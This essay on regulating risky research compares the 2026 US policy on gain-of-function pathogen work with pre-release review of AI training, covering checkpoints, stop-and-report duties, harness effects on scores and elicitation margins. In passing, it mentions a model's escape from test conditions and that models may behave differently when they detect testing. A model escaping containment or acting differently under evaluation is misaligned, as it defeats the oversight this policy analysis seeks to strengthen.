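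Even if forecasts were accurate, some projects that produce dangerous results would not get special review. Suppose experts correctly estimate that each of 500 projects has a 1 percent chance of producing a dangerous pathogen, and regard that as highly unlikely. None of the projects would need special review, yet on average five would produce such a pathogen. A 1 percent chance may be acceptable if the worst result is a minor outbreak but not if it is a pandemic, so the cut-off for special review should be lower when the possible harm is greater.

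It also matters when the forecast is made. In one NIH-funded project, the EcoHealth Alliance and the Wuhan Institute of Virology studied bat coronaviruses. NIH officials told GAO that the project fell outside the 2017 framework because nobody had shown that these viruses could infect people, and because the officials did not expect the experiments to make the viruses more dangerous. After an annual report described new hybrid viruses, NIH required the researchers to stop work on any hybrid whose growth increased by more than a stated amount.

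This condition was better than a forecast because it depended on a result the researchers could measure, but they also had to report that result. In 2021 NIH said that EcoHealth had failed to report one such result promptly, which EcoHealth denied. NIH also said that the project's viruses were too distantly related to the virus that causes COVID-19 to have been its source.

Later policies explicitly cover unexpected results. The 2024 policy applied to research that was expected to produce a listed outcome or that "does result" in one, according to the University of California's *Category 1 and Category 2 Research*. The 2026 policy covers research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" a listed outcome. A reviewer can judge the aim and the risk beforehand, but can learn what the research achieves only from the experiment. If a result may meet the definition, the scientist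 must stop immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours.

A scientist who reports such a result will probably lose the project, but one who fails to recognise and report it may lose all federal life-science funding for up to five years. The heavier penalty gives scientists a reason to report, provided there is a fair chance that someone will find out. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists say their work is not dangerous. But an audit of a statement made before the experiment can easily miss what happened afterwards.

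### Lists of agents and lists of outcomes

A list of agents largely avoids the forecasting problem, because a laboratory knows which virus is in its freezer and an inspector can check. Scientists with unlisted organisms also know that they can ignore the rule, but exempting them is dangerous if the next pandemic comes from an organism that nobody has listed.

Lists of dangerous organisms can be slow to cover new research, as COVID-19 showed. US laboratories must register before they can hold anything on the government's list of "select agents". The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) left the COVID-19 virus off that list because laboratories would have had to report every patient sample in which they found it. The law lets the agency waive such duties during an emergency, but only for 60 days. In November 2021, the CDC added certain hybrids of the COVID-19 and SARS viruses to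 the list, after an institution voluntarily disclosed its plans for related research. The new entry did not cover hybrids of two COVID-19 strains, and the next year scientists at Boston University posted results from one.

A list of outcomes can cover an organism that nobody has seen before, but reviewers who use it must predict an experiment's results. The list can also cover too much. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) reports on a workshop about the 2024 policy with 45 participants, including biosafety officers and scientists. One participant pointed out that researchers change which hosts ordinary laboratory organisms can infect "all the time". Another wanted a list for guidance but feared that people would treat everything outside it as automatically acceptable.

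The 2024 policy combined the two methods for its lower-risk category. The 2026 policy drops the limited list and relies on possible consequences (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*). Changing an organism's hosts is still one of its seven outcomes, but the change must also be capable of causing significant harm to society. That condition should exclude most routine work, though someone must judge whether each project meets it. A short list of agents that always need review, combined with an outcome test for the rest, would speed up decisions on obvious cases without exempting unfamiliar ones.

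### How the 2026 policy works

The policy's two broad categories are dangerous gain-of-function research, which the government will no longer fund, and international research of concern. In the second category, the government will not fund work in countries it considers a concern, or work by foreign institutions and individuals it has listed. It may fund other risky work abroad after checking that local oversight is adequate.

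Between banned and ordinary research, the policy places "potential" gain-of-function research, which could have one of the seven outcomes but may not meet the definition of dangerous research. The government may fund it after these steps:

1. The lead scientist states in writing whether the project meets either definition.
2. The institution confirms that statement and certifies the application under penalty of law. A committee of at least five experts without conflicts of interest helps the scientist weigh the risks and benefits and write a plan to reduce the risks.
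3. The funding agency checks the statement and sends potential gain-of-function projects to a single outside review body.
4. The review body makes a recommendation, if practicable within 90 days. Emergency and national security projects can get a review within 30 days.

The written statements have legal force because the policy makes compliance a condition of payment. An institution that makes a false statement could face a fraud claim and lose its grants.

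The policy calls the new body an "independent third-party" reviewer, although its members will include government officials. ASPR says a federally funded research centre will run the body to keep it independent. The body must name its members and publish an annual report, which addresses part of GAO's criticism of the old system. It still has to forecast whether a project that could produce a dangerous result carries a "substantial risk" of doing so, and the policy doesn't say how large a risk is substantial.

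The White House's policy on high-risk life sciences research exempts purely computational work unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. Scientists may therefore use federal money to develop an AI model that designs new pathogens, and the policy applies only when they propose to make such a pathogen. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the White House will instead convene a group to monitor developments in AI and biology. The exemption lets scientists study designs freely on a computer, but a funding rule cannot stop someone who obtains a design and makes the pathogen without a grant.

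### Arguments about the 2026 policy

The government argues that the policy replaces several subjective rules with one clear standard and makes everyone involved accountable (ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*). NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, adds that some research is too risky to pursue. Evidence on the benefits gives this view some support. GAO's 2026 report found that gain-of-function research had improved scientists' understanding of how pathogens infect people and spread, but that there was no broad agreement on how far it had led directly to vaccines or treatments.

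Supporters of the research reply that viruses mutate anyway, and that learning which changes are dangerous helps scientists recognise them in nature and prepare vaccines. Others think that safer methods, such as computer modelling or work on broadly effective vaccines, could provide much of the same benefit. Dangerous experiments may still be necessary to answer some questions. Their proponents say that nothing else can prove that a natural virus could acquire the ability to cause a pandemic.

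The new standard seems less clear than claimed. ASM (2026), the American microbiologists' society, finds the boundary between dangerous and potentially dangerous research ambiguous and the penalties high. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) quotes Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, as saying the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive". His criticism is especially credible because he supports the policy's aim.

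A vague rule with severe penalties can deter harmless work, since a scientist who is unsure may choose another subject. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, told Reardon she thought the policy was meant to chill infectious disease research of all kinds. The text doesn't establish that intention, and it expressly allows work on essential medical products. The policy could still have that effect, especially while projects wait for guidance. Published examples of approved and rejected projects would reduce the uncertainty, and participants in the 2024 workshop asked for real cases like these.

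Private research is a larger gap. The consulting firm Gryphon Scientific estimated in 2023 that a quarter of US research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector. Universities that receive federal life-science funding must report potentially dangerous work even when someone else pays for it, but the policy only encourages companies without such funding to follow it. According to the policy, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would take new legislation. Until then, a funding ban could move some of the work to companies or countries with less oversight, though many scientists could not easily replace a federal grant.

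### An AI training run as an experiment

The 2026 policy's distinction between what research seeks, what it risks and what it achieves is useful for AI training. A developer that rewards a model for breaking into computers seeks hacking ability, and a review before training could identify this from the training plan. Anthropic achieved hacking ability with Claude Mythos Preview without explicitly seeking it. Identifying a case like that before training would require a forecast of the model's abilities.

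Before training starts, a reviewer could examine:

- the planned amount of computation and the size of the model
- the sources of data and what the developer has filtered out
- the tasks and rewards planned for later training
- test results from earlier and smaller models
- security against theft, and plans for using the model inside the company.

A reviewer can learn about the developer's aims and precautions from these items more reliably than about the model's future abilities. The reviewer could still require, for example, better security or the removal of text about biological threats from the training data, without predicting exactly what the model would be able to do.

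Whether experts would expect a dangerous ability is a poor test for choosing which training runs to review. The Astra models' success on Zero Energy surprised even AISI, so experts might have exempted the runs that produced them. After such surprises, experts might reasonably expect some dangerous ability from every frontier model, and almost every run would need review. A ban on training with a "substantial risk" of dangerous ability could amount to a ban on frontier AI, whereas the pathogen policy could prohibit its highest-risk category because few projects were likely to fall into it. For AI, the expectation of danger is more useful for setting precautions than for deciding whether a developer may train a model.

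### What checkpoints add

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights that the developer saves during training so that a computer failure does not destroy weeks of work. Evaluators can test the checkpoint while training continues.

Suppose a training run lasts 90 days, uses computing power at a steady rate and takes ten times as much computation as the previous model's. A forecast from the previous model must cover more than three doublings of computation. A checkpoint from day 45 is one doubling from the end, and one from day 83 is about a tenth of a doubling away. If ability rises roughly with the logarithm of computation, testing later checkpoints leaves much less to predict.

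Checkpoints are less informative than this suggests, for two reasons. Developers often shrink the adjustments to the weights near the end of pre-training, which improves the model, so an earlier checkpoint can look worse than a finished model trained with the same computation. Post-training can then add a great deal of ability with little further computation. Evaluators would have to give checkpoints some post-training before testing them, and test again after each major stage of training, because a schedule based only on computation could miss the most important change.

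Testing a checkpoint also does not remove any danger it reveals. Security against theft therefore has to be in place before the first dangerous checkpoint exists, and nobody knows when that will be.

### A duty to stop and report

The 24-hour rule for pathogens could apply to AI training, but the law would have to define what triggers a halt and what must stop. The condition on the coronavirus grant is a better model for the trigger than a general duty to notice danger. A law could name a test and a score, such as completing a specified simulated attack without human help. A developer that skipped the test should face the same penalty as one that hid the result, because otherwise developers would have a reason not to test.

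Repeated tests produce false alarms. If each test has a 5 percent chance of wrongly signalling danger, and the errors are independent, testing 20 checkpoints gives a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm. After an alarm, the developer could pause, report the result and repeat the test within a few days. A longer halt would follow only if the second test confirmed the result.

Besides pausing training, the developer would have to stop ordinary internal use of the model and restrict access to its weights, while letting evaluators continue testing it. The tests would need secure conditions too, as GPT-5.6 Sol's escape shows. The regulator would need the power to inspect training records and decide when work could resume.

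A halt would be expensive but usually reversible, because the developer can restart from the checkpoint. If 100,000 chips cost $2 an hour each, leaving them idle costs $4.8 million a day, or $432 million over a 90-day review like the one for pathogens. The loss might be much smaller if the developer used the chips for other work. The developer would still have a strong reason to argue that a result fell just below the trigger, so someone else should be able to repeat the test.

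### Laws and proposals that reach training or internal use

Several AI rules already apply before release, though none of those in force in the table requires permission to begin training:

| Measure | Status | What it requires or would allow |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Notice to the European Commission, which can fall due before training ends |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Lighter tests at chosen points in a model's development |
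| California's SB 53 | In force | Regular summaries for the state of risks from internal use, by large developers |
| President Biden's 2023 order | Revoked in 2025 | Reports on current and planned training of the largest models |
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | A safety plan, security measures and a means of shutdown before training |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | Since revised | Federal power to suspend or restrict a model during development |
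| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Oversight of internal models and limits on how fast abilities grow |

SB 1047 came closest to the first stage of the pathogen policy because it would have required the developer to prepare precautions before training. But the developer would have written the safety plan itself and could have begun training without an official approving it. The EU's notice reaches an official early but does not make the developer wait.

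## Whether an AI capability is a fixed property of a model

One objection applies to every form of pre-release review for AI, however well legislators design it:

1. Review before sale works for chemicals and organisms because they keep their properties afterwards.
2. An AI model's capabilities change when people give it new tools, prompt it differently or train it further.
3. A review before release therefore certifies something that will not last.

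The first step overstates how fixed the properties of chemicals and organisms are, and the second treats two different kinds of change as one.

### Toxicity and virulence depend on circumstances

A chemical's toxicity depends on the dose, the species and the route of exposure. An adult can safely take up to 4 grams of the painkiller paracetamol a day, but 10 grams at once can destroy the liver. A single 500-milligram tablet can kill a cat, because cats have very little of an enzyme that people use to clear the drug. The gut absorbs almost none of the liquid mercury a person swallows, while the lungs absorb about 80 percent of inhaled mercury vapour.

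The harm a microbe does depends even more on the body it enters. Microbiologists long treated virulence, the ability to cause disease, as a stable property of the microbe. *Manipulation of host response and trajectory of parasite survival* traces this view to the nineteenth-century bacteriologist Robert Koch. The HIV pandemic made it hard to defend, because *Pneumocystis jirovecii*, a fungus that most people carry without harm, killed many patients whose immune systems HIV had damaged.

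About 25 years ago, Liise-anne Pirofski and Arturo Casadevall proposed an alternative, the damage-response framework (Nosanchuk, 2025, *mGem*). *The microbial damage and host response framework* sets out its three principles: disease results from an interaction between a host and a microbe, the outcome that matters is damage to the host, and that damage can come from the microbe, the host or both. An immune response that is too weak lets the microbe spread, and one that is too strong injures the body. The yeast *Candida albicans* can therefore live harmlessly in one person and cause a dangerous infection in another (Fidel, Yano and colleagues, 2020, *Applying the Host-Microbe Damage Response Framework to Candida Pathogenesis*).

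Labels such as "pathogen" and "non-pathogen" are relevant to a regulator, although *What is infectiveness and how is it involved in infection and immunity?* concludes from the framework that they are not. Smallpox killed about 30 percent of the people it infected and baker's yeast harms almost nobody, so a laboratory has good reason to treat them differently before it knows who might be exposed.

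### What stays the same

Paracetamol has the same molecular structure in a safe dose as in a fatal one, and the same tendency to damage the liver if someone takes too much. Philosophers call such a tendency a disposition. Salt, for example, is soluble even when dry, because it would dissolve if put in water.

A chemical's toxicity can be written as a function:

harm = f(dose, route, duration, body)

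A molecule's structure determines how its effects vary with dose and route of exposure, and the people who make and use the chemical determine the actual dose and route. Reviewers estimate some of these effects before the chemical is sold, then limit the dose or route. They never certify that it will have the same effect everywhere. Microbes are less stable because they mutate and pick up genes, so their effects under the same conditions can change after a review.

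An AI model's weights also stay the same after training stops, until someone alters them, and they determine how likely the model is to produce each possible output from a given input. A new prompt or tool changes the input but leaves the weights alone, much as a new dose or route of exposure leaves a chemical's structure unchanged. Of these changes, only further training makes the reviewed model a different product, because it changes the weights, more like a chemical reaction that turns one substance into another.

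A model's weights may be as stable as a molecule, but evaluators can explore much less of what a model can do than toxicologists can of what a chemical can do. A larger dose usually does at least as much harm as a smaller one, so toxicologists can test a few doses and learn a good deal about the doses in between. Prompts have no such order, and people keep inventing new tools for models to use after the review.

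### What it means for a model to have a capability

On one traditional account, a person can do something if they would succeed if they tried. The philosopher Keith Lehrer objected in 1968 that someone with an overwhelming horror of red sweets would succeed in picking one up if they tried, but cannot bring themselves to try. It therefore seems wrong to say that they can do it. On another account, a person can do something if there are circumstances in which they do it.

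In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) suggest that AI researchers usually rely on a version of the second account, in which a model has a capability if it reliably succeeds under some set of conditions. They object that a model can succeed for the wrong reason. For example, GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of questions about cause and effect, so its correct answers were poor evidence that it could reason about causes.

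Their own account combines the two. A model has a capability if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds at a task whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output was directed at that task. They call directing output at a task "trying" for convenience, without assuming that the model has intentions. Evaluators can often test whether a model is trying by varying the question. If a model is really adding 48 and 31, its answer should change when 48 becomes 49 but stay the same when the word "plus" replaces the plus sign.

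Harding and Sharadin identify the model with its weights and architecture. They treat prompts, tools and the method of choosing outputs as background conditions, like the lighting in a room where an expert examines a vase. On this view, a jailbreak reveals an ability the model already had, and a model that refuses to write malware has not failed at the task, because it has not attempted it.

Consider a model that writes a working cyberattack once in 1,000 tries. Harding and Sharadin leave open how reliable a model must be, and note that for some harmful abilities even one success may be a concern. The chance of at least one success in n independent tries is:

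1 − 0.999^n

If a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of writing a working attack program on each independent try, the chance of at least one success is about 10 percent in 100 tries, 63 percent in 1,000 and 95 percent in 3,000. An attacker can run each program to see whether it works, so software that generates 3,000 attempts and keeps the successful ones would be a fairly reliable weapon. If evaluators count that software as a background condition, the model has the capability.

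This does not make every model capable of everything. A program that picked text fragments at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would need about 10^100 tries to produce a particular answer 20 fragments long. A success rate of one in 1,000 also matters much less when each failure takes a lot of time or money. If every attempt to grow a virus took two weeks, 3,000 attempts in a row would take 115 years. A regulator should therefore ask how much time and money it takes to repeat the task and check the result, as well as how often the model succeeds.

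A model might be able to plan a chemical synthesis only when it has software for predicting reactions. On Harding and Sharadin's account, such a model has the ability, because the software is a background condition. However, they would treat very complex software around a model as creating a new model. They also suggest, as a general rule, that anything evaluators hold constant in every test should count as part of the model. This rule fits a hosted product well, since the developer supplies the same filters and tools to everyone.

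For a regulator, it is more useful to ask who can obtain the tool. If anyone can download it, the review should include it. The right test conditions also depend on how the developer releases the model. A model with published weights needs a much wider review because someone who has the weights can change everything, while someone who uses a model through a website can usually change only the prompt.

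### How much the setup changes a score

The clearest recent measurements come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar two-dimensional games whose rules and goals players must work out without instructions. People can solve all of the games. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need, so it is not simply the share of games solved.

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why GPT-5.6 Sol did badly in the standard harness. That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the oldest messages instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from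 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but the organisation behind the test later also found that the harness had a large effect. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 percent in the standard harness and 99.9 percent in one that used OpenAI's own features for reasoning and memory. The higher score also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

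GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. According to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on the setup adapted to OpenAI's models. Changing the setup therefore added almost 30 points, while the new version scored less than 8 points higher than the old one on the standard setup.

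| Model | Test | Weaker setup | Stronger setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | MATH-500 | 7.9% | 44–52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC-AGI-3, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3, semi-private games | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize uses the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup to compare models from different developers under the same conditions. The adapted setup measures how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. A regulator who wants to know the most harm a model could do needs the result from the adapted setup, because an attacker has no reason to use a harness that handicaps the model.

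The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* correctly attributes the gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores to the harness, but its headline suggests that the model contributed little to the higher score. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two kinds of help in OpenAI's experiment and reached only 38.3 percent, even though it was tested on public games, where it had done better than on the private ones. Most of the difference between 38.3 and Astra's 99.9 percent therefore probably comes from the models.

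A different harness might have helped the older model more. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, says its harness raised Claude Opus 5's score to 99.95 percent, compared with an official score of 30.16 percent. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and the two scores are comparable only if Strands used the same games as ARC Prize. If it did, a model can score far below its ability even with its developer's best setup.

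The Qwen result in the table shows how easily people can mistake elicitation for a new ability. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen* (2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016 percent of a small open model's weights. This raised the model's score on a set of competition mathematics problems from 7.9 to 48.1 percent. Before the edit, the model had repeated itself until it ran out of space on 93 percent of the problems. But when someone reran the test with long reasoning mode off, which is the default, the unedited model scored 44 to 52 percent. The edit had mostly fixed a fault that a setting could avoid. When Astra edited a Google model that rarely got stuck in this way, the score rose only from 6.8 to at most 7.7 percent.

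A model's score can therefore rise without any change to its weights, and changing the weights doesn't necessarily give it a new ability. To tell whether a new version has a new ability, a regulator has to compare it with the old one under the best conditions it can find for each.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and changes to the training data

A developer can change a model's capabilities by changing its training data. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Because the reduction came from training, it is in the weights, and an attacker can't get around it just by removing a filter.

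The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33 percent. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base and differs mainly in its later training, for which Moonshot used much more computation. That training apparently raised hacking ability far more than the data removal lowered it. A review of Kimi K3 would have revealed little about K3.1 Pro, despite their shared base.

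Moonshot published the new model's weights on November 4, so other people can now train it on the kind of material that Moonshot removed. The resulting model would be a different product, but a foreseeable one, so testers should try to restore the missing skill before a developer publishes a model's weights.

### Strong elicitation with a safety margin

When a review finds that a model has a dangerous ability, that finding lasts, contrary to the objection. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's simulated network, and no later prompt or tool can make that result untrue. A developer can add safeguards, but the finding still applies to the same weights. A finding that a model *lacks* a dangerous ability is much less reliable, because someone may discover a better way to bring the ability out.

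A finding that a model lacks a dangerous capability is more likely to last if reviewers have tried hard to prove it wrong. In 2025 Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained gpt-oss, a model whose weights the company planned to publish, to be as good as possible at dangerous biology and hacking tasks, and gave it a web browser for the biology. The trained model still did worse than o3, an earlier OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level. This is better evidence than a test of the original model alone, but it is still an estimate of what one team could achieve with the methods of 2025, so a cautious regulator would add a margin for later improvements.

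Toxicologists already use such margins. EPA's 2021 reference dose for GenX started from liver damage in mice. The agency converted the dose from the mouse study into an equivalent human dose of 0.01 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day, then divided it by four uncertainty factors:

- 10, because some people are more sensitive than others
- 3, for remaining differences between mice and people
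- 10, because the study was much shorter than a human lifetime
- 10, for gaps in the data, such as missing studies of some effects.

The factors multiply to 3,000. Dividing 0.01 milligrams, or 10,000 nanograms, by 3,000 gives about 3 nanograms, the figure EPA published.

An AI regulator could not use this calculation unchanged, because test scores cannot be scaled the way doses can. Multiplying GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3 percent by 1.5 gives more than 100 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on AISI's hardest network, and multiplying its score of zero by any factor still gives zero.

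Training computation might be a better unit. In 2023 Davidson and colleagues surveyed ways to improve a finished model, such as better prompts, tools and small amounts of further training, and estimated how much extra training computation would have produced the same gain. Most of the methods gave the same gain as multiplying the original training computation by more than 5, and some by more than 20. A regulator could ask whether a model trained with 20 times the computation would be dangerous. But such a model may not exist to test, so the answer would be a forecast, with all the weaknesses of predicting one model from another.

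Evaluators could build in a more practical margin by making the test easier than the real task. They could give the model the first ten steps of an attack, or a few hours of advice from an expert, and treat success as a warning that it might soon manage without help. They could adjust the amount of help based on how serious the harm would be.

International guidelines for many repeated-dose toxicity studies let a laboratory skip doses above 1,000 milligrams per kilogram per day if that dose causes no harm. For a 70-kilogram adult, this would be 70 grams a day, far more of an industrial chemical than anyone is likely to swallow. AI evaluators have no comparable maximum, because someone with more money can always run a model for longer or give it better tools. They can at best set a limit based on what a plausible attacker could afford.

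A model, unlike a chemical, may also behave differently when it detects that it is under test.

The largest gap is in the evidence for the size of the margin. Toxicologists can compare short and long studies of many chemicals to see how often a factor of 10 is enough. The AI results vary widely. A better setup multiplied the score by about 1.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra, almost 3 for GPT-5.6 Sol and around 6 for the small Qwen model. These examples drew attention partly because the gains were large, so they are a poor guide to the usual effect.

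Evaluators could start collecting the missing evidence by keeping old models and retesting them every six months with the latest tools and prompts. Because the weights would not change, any reliable improvement would show how far the original review had underestimated the model. After several years and enough models, a regulator could choose a margin that would have covered, say, 95 percent of past underestimates.
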